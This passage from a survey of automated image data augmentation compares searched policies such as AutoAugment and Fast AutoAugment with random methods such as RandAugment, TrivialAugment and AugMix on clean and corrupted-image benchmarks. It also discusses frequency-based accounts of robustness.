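| Reduced SVHN, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 13.2% | 32.5% | 8.2% |
| Reduced SVHN, Shake-Shake | 12.3% | 24.2% | 5.9% |
| Full SVHN, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

Cutout more than doubled the error of Wide-ResNet-28-10 on the small SVHN dataset but slightly reduced it on the full one, which has about 600,000 training images. Cubuk and colleagues don't explain the failure. The usual Cutout square for SVHN is 20 by 20 pixels, about 39% of the image, which may hide too much of a digit when the network has few examples to learn from. Cutout was available to the search, but none of the 25 sub-policies for SVHN uses it.

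The result supports fitting augmentation to the dataset. It is weaker evidence that an algorithm has to do the fitting, because the searched policy was compared with a single operation at a standard setting. A person who tried Cutout on the 1,000 images would have seen that it hurt performance and dropped it, as Cubuk and colleagues did when they trained on the reduced set.

### What the search cost

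Cubuk and colleagues estimate that the search took 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for SVHN and 15,000 for ImageNet. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train most neural networks. A single chip would need about seven months for the CIFAR-10 search and 20 months for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 estimate averages 20 minutes of GPU time for each of the 15,000 child models.

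The policies found by the search reduced the error of Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 from 3.1% with Cutout to 2.6%. They also raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3% to 77.6%.

A policy found on one dataset can be reused on others, which avoids the computation of a new search. Cubuk and colleagues applied the ImageNet policy to five smaller datasets, and error fell on all of them. For example, it fell from 19.4% to 13.1% on Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, and from 6.4% to 5.2% on photographs of cars. However, a policy works best on data similar to the data used in its search. The CIFAR-10 policy helped on SVHN, but less than the policy found on SVHN.

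The search did not have to take so much computation. Cubuk and colleagues wrote that they had used reinforcement learning "out of convenience" and that other search algorithms could do just as well. They credited the search space more than the algorithm, and even policies drawn at random from that space beat the baseline.

### Learning a schedule in one training run

In *Population Based Augmentation*, Ho, Liang and colleagues (2019) cut the search for CIFAR-10 to five GPU hours. They calculated that a new policy would cost about $7.50 at $1.50 per hour, compared with $7,500 for AutoAugment.

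Ho and colleagues' method trains 16 child networks in parallel. All start with every magnitude and probability at zero, because the researchers expected a network to need little augmentation early in training. After every three passes through the data, the program ranks the networks by their performance on held-out images, and each network in the worst quarter copies the weights and augmentation settings of one in the best quarter. The program then redraws each copied setting at random with 20% probability, and otherwise moves it up or down by zero to three steps. The sequence of settings that led to the best network becomes a schedule of which augmentation to use at each stage of training.

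Finding a schedule takes less computation than finding a fixed policy, even though there are far more possible schedules. Ho and colleagues explain that augmentation affects accuracy mostly near the end of training, so judging a fixed policy requires an almost complete training run from scratch. Two schedules that are identical for the first 50 passes can share the computation for those passes, and only the later passes need separate runs. The whole search takes about as much computation as training 16 small networks, whereas AutoAugment trained 15,000.

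The schedule gave Wide-ResNet-28-10 an error of 2.58% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 2.68% that Ho and colleagues list for AutoAugment. On SVHN, their best network had an error of 1.1%, compared with 1.0% for AutoAugment's. The schedule changes from pass to pass, but it is still a searched policy because it is set before the final classifier is trained and does not adjust to that classifier's progress.

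### Scoring policies without retraining

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fast AutoAugment*, avoid training a new network for every candidate. They split the training data into two parts, M and A, and train a network once on M. Then they apply each candidate policy T to the images in A and measure how well the trained network classifies the altered images:

$$T^{*} = \arg\max_{T}\; \text{accuracy}\big(\theta_M \,\big|\, T(A)\big)$$

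Here θ_M stands for the trained network's parameters, which don't change during the search. Lim and colleagues call this density matching. They reason that if the network can still classify the altered images, those images resemble its training data and can fill gaps in it. For example, if the network classifies 90% of the unaltered images in A correctly, 89% after slight rotation and 60% after inversion, the search would rank slight rotation above inversion.

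Fast AutoAugment picks candidates using Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the scores so far and tries policies that the model predicts will do well. It repeats the search on five splits of the training data and pools the best policies. The search took 3.5 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and 450 for ImageNet, although on a newer type of GPU than AutoAugment used.

Fast AutoAugment's accuracy was close to AutoAugment's. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 had an error of 22.4% with either method, while the larger ResNet-200 had an error of 19.4% with Fast AutoAugment and 20.0% with AutoAugment. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the largest network had an error of 11.7% with Fast AutoAugment and 10.7% with AutoAugment. Lewy and Mańdziuk point out that AutoAugment, Population Based Augmentation and Fast AutoAugment all assume that a small proxy task can identify policies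 that work at full scale. Lim and colleagues found some evidence against that assumption, since policies found with a small network helped large networks less than policies searched on the large networks directly.

Density matching also looks like a poor guide to robustness. It gives low scores to alterations that the network can't yet handle, though training on those may improve the network most. AutoAugment, by contrast, trains each child network on the altered images before testing it. Lim and colleagues tested only clean accuracy, so it is still unknown whether this difference matters under distribution shift.

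### Searching by gradient

A differentiable search uses gradients to adjust the policy, as in ordinary network training. A choice between Rotate and Invert is all or nothing, so it has no gradient. *Faster AutoAugment* (2019) instead applies every operation and blends the results. With weights of 0.7 for Rotate, 0.2 for ShearX and 0.1 for Invert, the output is mostly the rotated image, with faint traces of the other two. Small changes in the weights then produce small changes in the image, so the program can calculate which changes would improve the policy.

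*Faster AutoAugment* trains a second network, a critic, to measure how far the altered images as a group lie from the originals, and adjusts the policy to shrink that distance. The more natural goal would be a low loss on held-out images, which the paper describes as too demanding in time and memory. As with density matching, shrinking the distance pulls the altered images towards the data that the classifier already has.

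*Deep AutoAugment* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists a search time for Faster AutoAugment of 0.23 GPU hours on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on ImageNet. The faster search lost some of the accuracy gain. In the paper's ImageNet comparison, ResNet-50 reached 76.5% with Faster AutoAugment and 76.3% with standard training. DADA, another differentiable method, took even less search time and reached 77.5%, so a gradient-based search can keep the gain. Zheng and colleagues warn that blending creates a mismatch, because the search uses mixtures of operations while the final policy applies them one at a time.

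### Searching for the whole pipeline

Zheng and colleagues object that earlier searches were not fully automatic. On CIFAR-10, for example, AutoAugment adds its two searched operations to random flips, crops and a fixed Cutout step that people chose by hand. Deep AutoAugment includes flips, crops and Cutout in the search space and builds the whole sequence from scratch.

AutoAugment's operations and magnitudes alone give about 10¹¹ possible sequences of five operations, so Deep AutoAugment adds one layer at a time. Each layer is a probability distribution over 139 options, each a single operation at one magnitude. The search tunes each new layer while keeping the earlier ones fixed.

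To score an option, the method compares gradients. A gradient is the list of changes to a network's weights that would raise its loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Deep AutoAugment computes one gradient, g, from altered copies of a training image and another, v, from a batch of unaltered held-out images. It then measures how closely their directions agree:

$$\cos(v, g) = \frac{v \cdot g}{\|v\|\,\|g\|}$$

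For example, a network with two weights might have a gradient of (3, 4) on the held-out images. If rotated copies give (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so training on them changes the weights in almost the same direction as training on the held-out images would. If inverted copies give (−4, 3), the similarity is 0, and the search would shift probability from inversion to rotation. The search also subtracts a penalty when an option's score varies greatly from image to image, to avoid favouring options that suit only a few images.

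The search effectively decides its own length. By the sixth layer, the most likely option was to leave the image alone, and further layers brought no gain. It also assigned high probability to flips, crops and Cutout, the operations that people had been adding by hand. Zheng and colleagues report the following comparison:

| Method | GPU hours, CIFAR | GPU hours, ImageNet | ResNet-50 accuracy on ImageNet |
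|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 5,000 | 15,000 | 77.6% |
| Population Based Augmentation | 5 | not reported | not reported |
| Fast AutoAugment | 3.5 | 450 | 77.6% |
| Faster AutoAugment | 0.23 | 2.3 | 76.5% |
| DADA | 0.1 | 1.3 | 77.5% |
| Deep AutoAugment | 9 | 96 | 78.3% |

The search hours are only roughly comparable because the searches ran on different chips, but the savings over AutoAugment are far too large for hardware to explain. Full automation contributed little to Deep AutoAugment's lead in accuracy. A version with one searched layer, followed by the usual hand-picked operations, came within 0.22 points of the full method. The gradient comparison therefore seems to matter more than removing human choices. The comparison's target is still a batch of ordinary images, and Zheng and colleagues report only clean accuracy.

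### Language models that write transformations

All these searches choose from operations that people supplied. A language model that writes code can instead produce a whole transformation program, with combinations and settings that no fixed list contains. Shrestha, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Brute Force to Semantic Insight*, tried this on CIFAR-10. They first generated 6,000 programs by combining standard operations at random, and scored each by training a network with it for one pass through the data. Then they trained a code-writing model on pairs of programs to turn the worse one into the better one. Over repeated rounds, the model wrote ten new programs at a time, and the researchers added the best ones to its training examples.

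The average accuracy from the new programs rose from 43% to 56%, while the best scores stayed roughly level. The model had therefore become more reliable at writing good programs, but it had not clearly found better ones than the random search had.

A follow-up, *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026), added CIFAR-100, SVHN and a second language model. The researchers retrained up to ten of the best programs from each source for 20 passes. They also trained once with AutoAugment, without tuning it. The table shows the best accuracy on clean test images.

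| Dataset | AutoAugment | Best of 6,000 random programs | Best program from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.8% | 50.3% | 58.3% |
| SVHN | 94.8% | 93.9% | 95.9% |

The winning program for CIFAR-100 was one of ten candidates generated by a model without special training. The other two winning programs came from a model that generated 270 candidates after being trained on the results of the random search, so finding them also required running that search.

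These margins don't show that language models design better augmentation than AutoAugment. Each result comes from one training run, and 20 passes is very short for policies like AutoAugment's, which slow early learning but improve accuracy later. On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment did worse here than no augmentation, which scored 76.6%. Shrestha and colleagues also chose candidates by their score after a single pass, which on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 barely predicted their accuracy after 20.

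Image size could also account for part of the gain. The random programs all resized images to 64 by 64 pixels, while a language model can write its own resizing step. Shrestha and colleagues report in the earlier paper that their model learned to associate a size of 256 with high accuracy. Enlarging every image equally can help a network, but it adds no variety to the training data.

Neither paper tested robustness to corrupted or naturally shifted images. Both used accuracy on ordinary images to select programs and to report final results. A language model could write a program that adds fog or sensor noise, which AutoAugment's list of operations doesn't allow, but a search that rewards only accuracy on clean images doesn't select for these effects.

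## Does searching for a policy beat sampling operations at random?

A searched policy makes a classifier's training images more varied and sets how often and how strongly each operation is applied. The variety alone might explain the gain, so researchers compare searched policies with policies that apply similar operations at random. Random selection might do badly because, as Yang and colleagues note, a program that doesn't control the type and strength of the operations may produce near-duplicates of the training images or pictures that no longer show the object. But people prevent much of this in advance by choosing the list of operations and capping the strength of each.

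Simple random methods have matched searched policies on clean images. On corrupted images, random sampling did better than the searched policies for small ones but worse on ImageNet.

### AutoAugment against random policies

In the AutoAugment paper, Cubuk and colleagues tested random policies on clean CIFAR-10 images with a Wide-ResNet-28-10. They first kept the searched operations but randomized their probabilities and magnitudes, then randomized the operations too. They averaged each result over 20 runs.

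| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 3.9% |
| Flips, crops and Cutout | 3.1% |
| Wholly random policy | 3.1% |
| Searched operations, random probabilities and magnitudes | 3.0% |
| Searched policy | 2.6% |

The searched policy beat random policies by 0.5 points, or 50 of the 10,000 test images. This lead is unlikely to be due to chance, since the random policies had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points and the best of them had an error of 3.0%. Randomizing the probabilities and magnitudes removed most of the lead, so these settings seem to have mattered more than the choice of operations.

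Cubuk and colleagues also conclude that random policies improve on the baseline. The random policies' 3.1% error is lower than the baseline's 3.9%, but the random runs probably included Cutout, because AutoAugment's usual CIFAR-10 training includes it as a fixed step and the ablation used "the same training procedure as before". If they did, they should be compared with Cutout alone, which also has an error of 3.1%. The random operations then added nothing on average, and the search accounts for the entire improvement over Cutout. If the random runs omitted Cutout, the random operations cut the error from 3.9% to 3.1% by themselves. The paper doesn't list the steps of the random runs separately, but its wording fits better with Cutout being included.

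The program drew each of these random policies once, before training, so a poor choice of rotation angle stayed in place for the whole run. Later random methods draw again for every image.

### RandAugment's two numbers

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) drops the separate search, although three of its four authors had also helped design AutoAugment. Its 14 operations include one that leaves the image unchanged. For each training image, it draws N operations uniformly at random, with replacement, and applies them in turn at a shared magnitude M.

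With N = 2, there are 14² = 196 possible sequences of operations. Magnitudes follow AutoAugment's scale, where 10 is the top of the original range, but M can go higher. For rotation, 10 means 30°, so M = 9 gives 27° in either direction. A photograph of a goldfinch might be rotated by 27° and posterised in one epoch, then sheared and brightened in the next, always at magnitude 9.

Someone still has to choose N and M. Cubuk and colleagues used grid search, training the classifier with different combinations of a few candidate values and keeping the best combination. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they tried three values of N and six of M, or 18 combinations, and settled on N = 2 and M = 9. For CIFAR-10, they fixed N at 3 and tried five magnitudes.

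RandAugment is therefore a small search on the real task. In *TrivialAugment*, Müller and Hutter (2021) estimate that this search takes 4 to 80 times as much computation as a single training run, compared with 40 to 800 times for AutoAugment. They also point out that Cubuk and colleagues tried a different set of candidate values for each task, and that such a set is hard to choose for a new task without experience. For instance, the candidates for M ran from 5 to 15 for ResNet-50 but from 17 to 31 for EfficientNet-B7, a much larger network.

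The RandAugment paper gives these accuracies on clean test images:

| Dataset and network | Standard training | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 96.1% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 81.2% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| SVHN without extra images, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 96.9% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B5 | 83.2% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
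| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0% | 84.4% | 85.0% |

With ResNet-50, AutoAugment's 15,000 GPU hours of search gave no advantage over RandAugment, which tunes only two numbers. RandAugment leads by 0.6 points with EfficientNet-B7, but this doesn't show that choosing operations at random is better than searching for a policy. Cubuk and colleagues tuned RandAugment's magnitude on EfficientNet-B7 itself, while AutoAugment's policy came from a search on a much smaller network. They also took the EfficientNet results for standard augmentation and AutoAugment from an earlier paper, so differences in training could contribute to the gap.

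The SVHN result also makes it doubtful that AutoAugment gained much by favouring Invert for house numbers. RandAugment did at least as well without Invert, using the same operations that it uses for animals and vehicles.

### Why a proxy task can mislead

AutoAugment's proxy task for ImageNet used a small network and 6,000 images from 120 of the 1,000 classes. Cubuk and colleagues tested whether a policy found this way suits the full task by varying the network size and the number of training images, both of which a proxy task reduces.

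The best augmentation magnitude rose with network width across Wide-ResNets of seven widths, each trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with one random operation per image and magnitudes from 0 to 30. It also rose with training set size when Wide-ResNet-28-10 was trained on sets of eight different sizes. Each measurement was the average of 20 runs.

The effect of width is unsurprising, because a larger network can memorise its training images more easily and stronger alterations make that harder. The effect of dataset size is more surprising. The best magnitude was lower on small datasets, even though they are also easy to memorise and augmentation helped more on them, with a gain of 3.0 points in one case compared with 1.5 on a larger set. Cubuk and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that strong alterations obscure the little information in a small dataset.

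Mild alterations work best for small networks and small datasets, so a policy tuned on a small proxy task is likely to be too weak at full scale. The EfficientNet-B5 results fit this. Its best augmentation magnitude was 17, compared with 9 for ResNet-50, and AutoAugment's fixed policy improved its accuracy by only 0.1 points, while RandAugment improved it by 0.7.

A poor magnitude doesn't always reduce accuracy much, however. On CIFAR-10, RandAugment did no better than AutoAugment, even with a magnitude tuned to each network. The AutoAugment paper also reported that policies did not seem sensitive to the number of images in the CIFAR-10 proxy task. The case against proxy tasks is therefore strongest for large networks on ImageNet.

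Searching for a policy helps more when the proxy task resembles the final task. On a reduced CIFAR-10 of 4,000 images, the same size as the set used in AutoAugment's search, Wide-ResNet-28-10 reached 87.7% accuracy with AutoAugment and 86.8% with RandAugment. On the full dataset, AutoAugment's lead shrank to 0.1 points. The search seems to have found a policy that helped mainly on the small dataset.

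Cubuk and colleagues also tried learning how often RandAugment should use each operation, adjusting the probabilities with gradients through a version of Fast AutoAugment's density matching. This raised Wide-ResNet-28-10's accuracy by 0.6 points on the reduced dataset and 0.1 on the full one. The method requires applying all 14 operations to every image, so they didn't try it on ImageNet. Giving rotation its own magnitude raised accuracy by less than 0.2 points, and doing the same for horizontal translation raised it by less than 0.1.

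The choice of operations still matters. In tests on CIFAR-10 without the usual flips, crops and Cutout, adding rotation to a random selection of operations raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, and adding either horizontal or vertical shear raised it by 0.9. Posterising lowered it by 0.3, and most colour operations made almost no difference. AutoAugment's search had favoured colour operations on the same dataset and rarely used shears. The results may differ because AutoAugment's networks were already trained with flips and crops, leaving less for other geometric operations to contribute.

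### TrivialAugment leaves nothing to tune

TrivialAugment applies one operation to each image, with every operation equally likely, and draws the operation's strength at random from 31 levels. It therefore has no equivalent of RandAugment's N or M to tune, although people still choose the operations and the range of strengths. Most of Müller and Hutter's reported results use wider ranges than RandAugment's.

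The table compares the method's clean accuracy with published results for the other methods. The models are Wide-ResNet-28-10 for CIFAR and SVHN and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Standard training | AutoAugment | RandAugment | TrivialAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.2% | 82.9% | 83.3% | 84.3% |
| SVHN without extra images | 97.1% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
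| ImageNet | 77.2% | 77.6% | 77.6% | 78.1% |

TrivialAugment's lead is less certain than it looks, because Müller and Hutter ran the standard and TrivialAugment networks with their own code but took the other two columns from earlier papers. Their standard ResNet-50 reached 77.2%, while the AutoAugment paper's reached 76.3%. TrivialAugment gained 0.9 points over its own baseline, and AutoAugment gained 1.3 over its own.

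Müller and Hutter reran four rival methods in one codebase, using published policies for AutoAugment, RandAugment and Fast AutoAugment. RandAugment's lead on SVHN disappeared in these reruns. Read cautiously, the evidence suggests that TrivialAugment performs about as well as the searched policies, which is remarkable for a method with no search.

TrivialAugment's success with random strengths also needs explaining, because random strengths did badly in AutoAugment's ablation. With Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, TrivialAugment has an error of 2.5%, compared with 3.0% for AutoAugment with random probabilities and magnitudes. The two methods probably altered images by a similar amount. If a random policy's probabilities average one half, its pairs of operations alter each image about once on average, as TrivialAugment does.

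The results probably differ because TrivialAugment draws a new strength for every image, so a bad draw affects only one image. This is an inference, since the two experiments also differ in their operations, ranges and training code. The RandAugment paper offers some support. It found that a magnitude redrawn at random did as well as a tuned constant one, with accuracies of 97.3% and 97.2%.

TrivialAugment also matched Adversarial AutoAugment, a much more elaborate method that changes its policy during training to favour alterations the classifier gets wrong. Adversarial AutoAugment trains on eight altered versions of each batch of images. When Müller and Hutter also used eight versions per batch with TrivialAugment, Wide-ResNet-28-10 reached 98.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 84.6% on CIFAR-100. The published results for Adversarial AutoAugment are 98.1% and 84.5%, and the differences are within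 the margin of error.

Newer work hasn't overturned these results, but it addresses somewhat different questions. Ferreira (2025), in *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning*, reports that learned augmentation strategies improved self-supervised learning, in which a network first trains on images without labels. Self-supervised learning may depend on augmentation differently than ordinary classification does, so the gain doesn't show that search would beat random sampling for an ordinary classifier. The 2026 experiments with transformation programs written by language models included random programs, but the training runs were too short to establish whether search is better.

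### Random sampling on corrupted images

None of these comparisons tested robustness. The RandAugment paper left robustness as an open question, and Müller and Hutter could compare TrivialAugment with AugMix only on clean ImageNet accuracy, where TrivialAugment led by about half a percentage point.

In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues compared searched and random policies on corrupted images. The searched policy was AutoAugment without the operations that overlap with the test corruptions. The random version draws a new policy for each image from the remaining operations, and it also draws each operation's magnitude at random, whereas RandAugment tunes its magnitude. The CIFAR columns below give average error for Wide-ResNet-40-2, and the ImageNet-C column gives mCE for ResNet-50. Lower is better for both metrics.

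| Method | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.9% | 53.3% | 80.6 |
| Reduced AutoAugment | 23.9% | 49.6% | 72.7 |
| Random operations | 17.0% | 43.6% | 76.1 |
| AugMix | 11.2% | 35.9% | 68.4 |

Random sampling beat the searched policy by 6 to 7 points on the two CIFAR benchmarks, though that comparison used only one network. On ImageNet-C, the searched policy did better by 3.4 points of mCE. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies with the original image, did best on all three benchmarks.

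Clean accuracy would not have revealed these differences. The same Wide-ResNet had a clean CIFAR-10 error of 4.8% with reduced AutoAugment and 4.9% with AugMix, but its error on corrupted images was more than twice as high with AutoAugment. Searching for the highest clean accuracy would have slightly favored the less robust network.

The searched policy scored at least as well as random sampling on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, so their ranking doesn't depend on how mCE weights the corruptions. Pixelation accounts for nearly a third of the gap, with corruption errors of 57 for the searched policy and 73 for random operations. Fog contributes the next most, with errors of 64 and 72. The searched policy even beat AugMix on pixelation, fog and brightness.

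The AugMix paper also tests stability by measuring how often a prediction changes between nearly identical video frames. The searched and random policies almost tied, with normalised rates of 51.7 and 52.2, while AugMix scored 37.4. On ImageNet, searching therefore has a clearer advantage in corruption error than in stability.

### What mixing and the consistency loss add

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much AugMix's blending and consistency loss each contribute by training the Wide-ResNet with and without them:

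| Training images | CIFAR-10-C, ordinary loss | CIFAR-10-C, with consistency loss | CIFAR-100-C, ordinary loss | CIFAR-100-C, with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random operations, no blending | 17.0% | 14.7% | 43.6% | 40.8% |
| Random operations, blended | 13.1% | 11.2% | 39.8% | 35.9% |

On CIFAR-10-C, blending lowered the error by 3.9 points with the ordinary loss and by 3.5 points with the consistency loss. The consistency loss lowered it by 2.3 points without blending and by 1.9 points with it. Each therefore helped almost as much with the other as without it. On CIFAR-100-C, each helped somewhat more when the other was present.

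Random operations made the largest difference, cutting the error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.9% to 17.0%. That is 9.9 of the 15.7 points that separate standard training from full AugMix. Blending alone, with the ordinary loss, also beat the searched policy by more than 10 points, so the consistency loss can't explain AugMix's lead on CIFAR-10-C.

More mixing can increase error. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied AugMix on top of Mixup, error rose from 11.2% to 13.3%. They suspect the extra blending produced images that no longer matched their labels. The ablation covers only the CIFAR datasets, so it can't show how much each part contributed to AugMix's mCE of 68.4 on ImageNet-C.

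### Three error rates for AutoAugment

Published errors for AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C differ widely. Yin and colleagues report about 14%, and Hendrycks and colleagues report 23.9%. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, report 19.4%. The three experiments used different versions of the policy and did not all use the same network:

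| Error with AutoAugment | Error with standard training | Network | Operations removed from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 14% | 22.7% | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Brightness, contrast |
| 19.4% | 27.0% | Wide-ResNet-40-2 | None |
| 23.9% | 26.9% | Wide-ResNet-40-2 | Brightness, contrast, colour, sharpness, Cutout |

The gap between 19.4% and 23.9% probably comes mostly from the removed operations. Mintun and colleagues copied the AugMix paper's network and training settings, and their error with standard training is within 0.1 points of that paper's. They kept the overlapping operations to study how similarity between training and test affects the error. They also applied the corruptions in memory, without saving compressed image files. This can change results on corruptions with fine detail, but it would also have affected the error with standard training, which barely differs between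 the two papers.

The errors with standard training already differ by 4.3 points, which accounts for most of the gap between 14% and 19.4% with AutoAugment. Yin and colleagues used a network with a widening factor of 10, compared with 2 for the others, and slightly different training settings and corruptions. The published figures don't separate the effects of these differences. The removed operations can't explain why Yin and colleagues had the lowest error, because Mintun and colleagues removed none and had a higher error.

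Compared with standard training in the same paper, AutoAugment lowered the error by about 9, 8 and 3 percentage points respectively. The 23.9% figure is the fairest test on corruptions the policy hasn't seen, but it comes from a policy with parts removed, and no search has optimised what remains. Quoting it as AutoAugment's robustness understates what the complete policy achieves on this benchmark.

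### Why the order might reverse on ImageNet

The AugMix paper doesn't explain why random sampling wins on CIFAR and loses on ImageNet, and any explanation is conjecture. Removing the overlapping operations may have damaged the CIFAR policy more than the ImageNet policy. The removed operations fill 16 of the 50 slots in the published CIFAR-10 policy, and six of its 25 sub-policies would lose both operations and leave the image unaltered. In the ImageNet policy, they fill only 9 of 50 slots, and two sub-policies would lose both operations. These counts assume that Hendrycks and colleagues started from the published policies and deleted operations without replacing them.

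The three CIFAR-10-C figures suggest that removing the overlapping operations explains only part of the difference. The complete policy, which kept those operations, had an error of 19.4% in the experiment by Mintun and colleagues. Random sampling from the reduced list had an error of 17.0%, still 2.4 points lower, with the same network and similar training. The two results come from different papers, so a gap of this size is suggestive at best.

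Variety could account for the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues note that random sampling produces more varied images, which can make up for its lack of optimisation. CIFAR-10 has far fewer training images than ImageNet, so extra variety may help more there.

Longer training could also explain some of the searched policy's lead on ImageNet-C. The AugMix paper says that AutoAugment and AugMix trained for 180 passes through ImageNet, but doesn't say separately how long the random version trained.

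## Why does augmentation help against some corruptions and not others?

Augmentation rarely helps equally against all corruptions. Training on noisy images, for example, makes a network better at classifying noisy images but worse at classifying foggy ones. Yin and colleagues attribute this pattern to how fine or coarse each corruption's damage is, while Mintun and colleagues attribute it to how closely a corruption resembles something in the training images. Other researchers study more generally how far an augmentation should move images from the originals.

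### Image frequency

Any image is a sum of patterns of light and dark stripes, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. Frequency measures how closely the stripes are packed. Low frequencies produce gradual changes, such as the shading across a sky, while high frequencies produce changes from one pixel to the next, such as the grain of fur. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern in an image.

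Most of the energy in a photograph is at low frequencies. To find which frequencies each corruption affects, Yin and colleagues subtracted the original image from the corrupted one and applied the Fourier transform to the difference. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so it has a larger share of its energy at high frequencies than a photograph does. Many blurs remove or change fine detail, so the difference they produce is also weighted towards high frequencies. Fog and contrast act mainly at low frequencies.

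Lowering the contrast moves each pixel a fixed fraction of the way towards the image's average brightness. If the average is 100 and the fraction is one half, a pixel of 180 drops by 40 and a pixel of 60 rises by 20. The difference between the original and the altered image is therefore a faint negative of the original, with nearly the same mix of frequencies.

Yin and colleagues hypothesised that noise training teaches a network to ignore fine detail, which the noise makes unreliable, and to depend more on coarse detail. To test this, they trained one CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise and another on images passed through a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. The filter forces the network to depend on coarse detail, as noise training is supposed to teach it to do. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, with AutoAugment run without its brightness and contrast operations.

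| Test images | Standard training | Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 92% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 74% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 88% | 76% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 92% | 71% |
| Defocus blur | 85% | 84% | 91% | 92% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 86% | 85% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 82% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 69% | 95% |
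| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 83% | 86% |

Noise training raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 92% but lowered it on contrast from 82% to 57%. The filter raised and lowered accuracy on mostly the same corruptions, which supports the hypothesis. Defocus and motion blur are exceptions, since the filter raised accuracy on both and noise training slightly lowered it, so noise training must do more than make a network ignore high frequencies.

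On ImageNet, a filter that removes the lowest frequencies raised accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and on contrast from 44% to 49%, but lowered it on the other ten corruptions tested. On CIFAR-10, the filter lowered accuracy on everything, most of all on high-frequency corruptions.

### The Fourier heat map

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added one stripe pattern at a time to test images and recorded the error:

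$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

U is a single stripe pattern scaled to length 1, v sets its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. For CIFAR-10, v was 4, which typically changes each pixel by an eighth of the brightness range. The Fourier heat map plots the error for every pattern, with the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest towards the edges.

The network with standard training made many errors at all but low frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both sharply lowered the error at high frequencies, but they also shrank the range of low frequencies where error was low. In a separate test with noise restricted to the very lowest frequencies, the standard network had less than half the error of the other two.

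Of the three ImageNet heat maps compared, AutoAugment's had the largest low-error area around the centre. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the variety of its operations, because training on many kinds of change is less likely to favour one range of frequencies. They also found frequencies at which AutoAugment made the network less robust than standard training did, and urge researchers to check new methods for such weaknesses.

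The frequency account therefore supports using mixed policies over a single operation, but it gives no reason to prefer a searched mixture to a hand-designed one. The experiments don't settle this either, because they didn't include a random mixture of AutoAugment's operations. On ImageNet, noise training alone did nearly as well as the searched policy, averaging 57% on 12 corruptions, compared with 59% for AutoAugment and 51% for standard training. However, three of the 12 corruptions were types of noise, including the Gaussian noise used in training.

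### A prediction that failed

If frequency decided everything, training on low-frequency noise should help with fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise". They measured the average strength of each stripe pattern in the fog corruption, then generated random noise with the same strengths. Training on this noise made accuracy on fog worse at every severity:

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
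|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Training on fog noise | 91% | 87% | 81% | 72% | 46% |

The heat map showed that the network had become more robust to individual low-frequency patterns, but it hadn't become more robust to fog. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much information, while ignoring coarse detail loses most of what a photograph contains. Another possible reason is that an image's appearance depends on how its patterns line up as well as how strong they are. Fog's patterns line up to form clouds, whereas fog noise combines patterns of the same strength at random.

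Another experiment in the paper also suggests that frequency isn't the full explanation. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one corruption and tested each network on the one left out. Accuracy reached 93% on shot noise and 94% on Gaussian blur, close to the level on clean images. On fog it was 91%, barely above the 90% from standard training, even though the training images included contrast changes, which are low-frequency like fog. The training set included corruptions closely related to shot noise (speckle noise) and Gaussian blur (defocus blur), but none closely related to fog.

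### Measuring similarity to a corruption

Augmentation operations can resemble a corruption when a policy combines them. Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on blends of several altered copies of an image, using one type of operation per network, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric operations lowered the error considerably, but colour operations didn't. None of the networks had trained on motion blur, but overlaid copies of an image shifted by different amounts look much like it.

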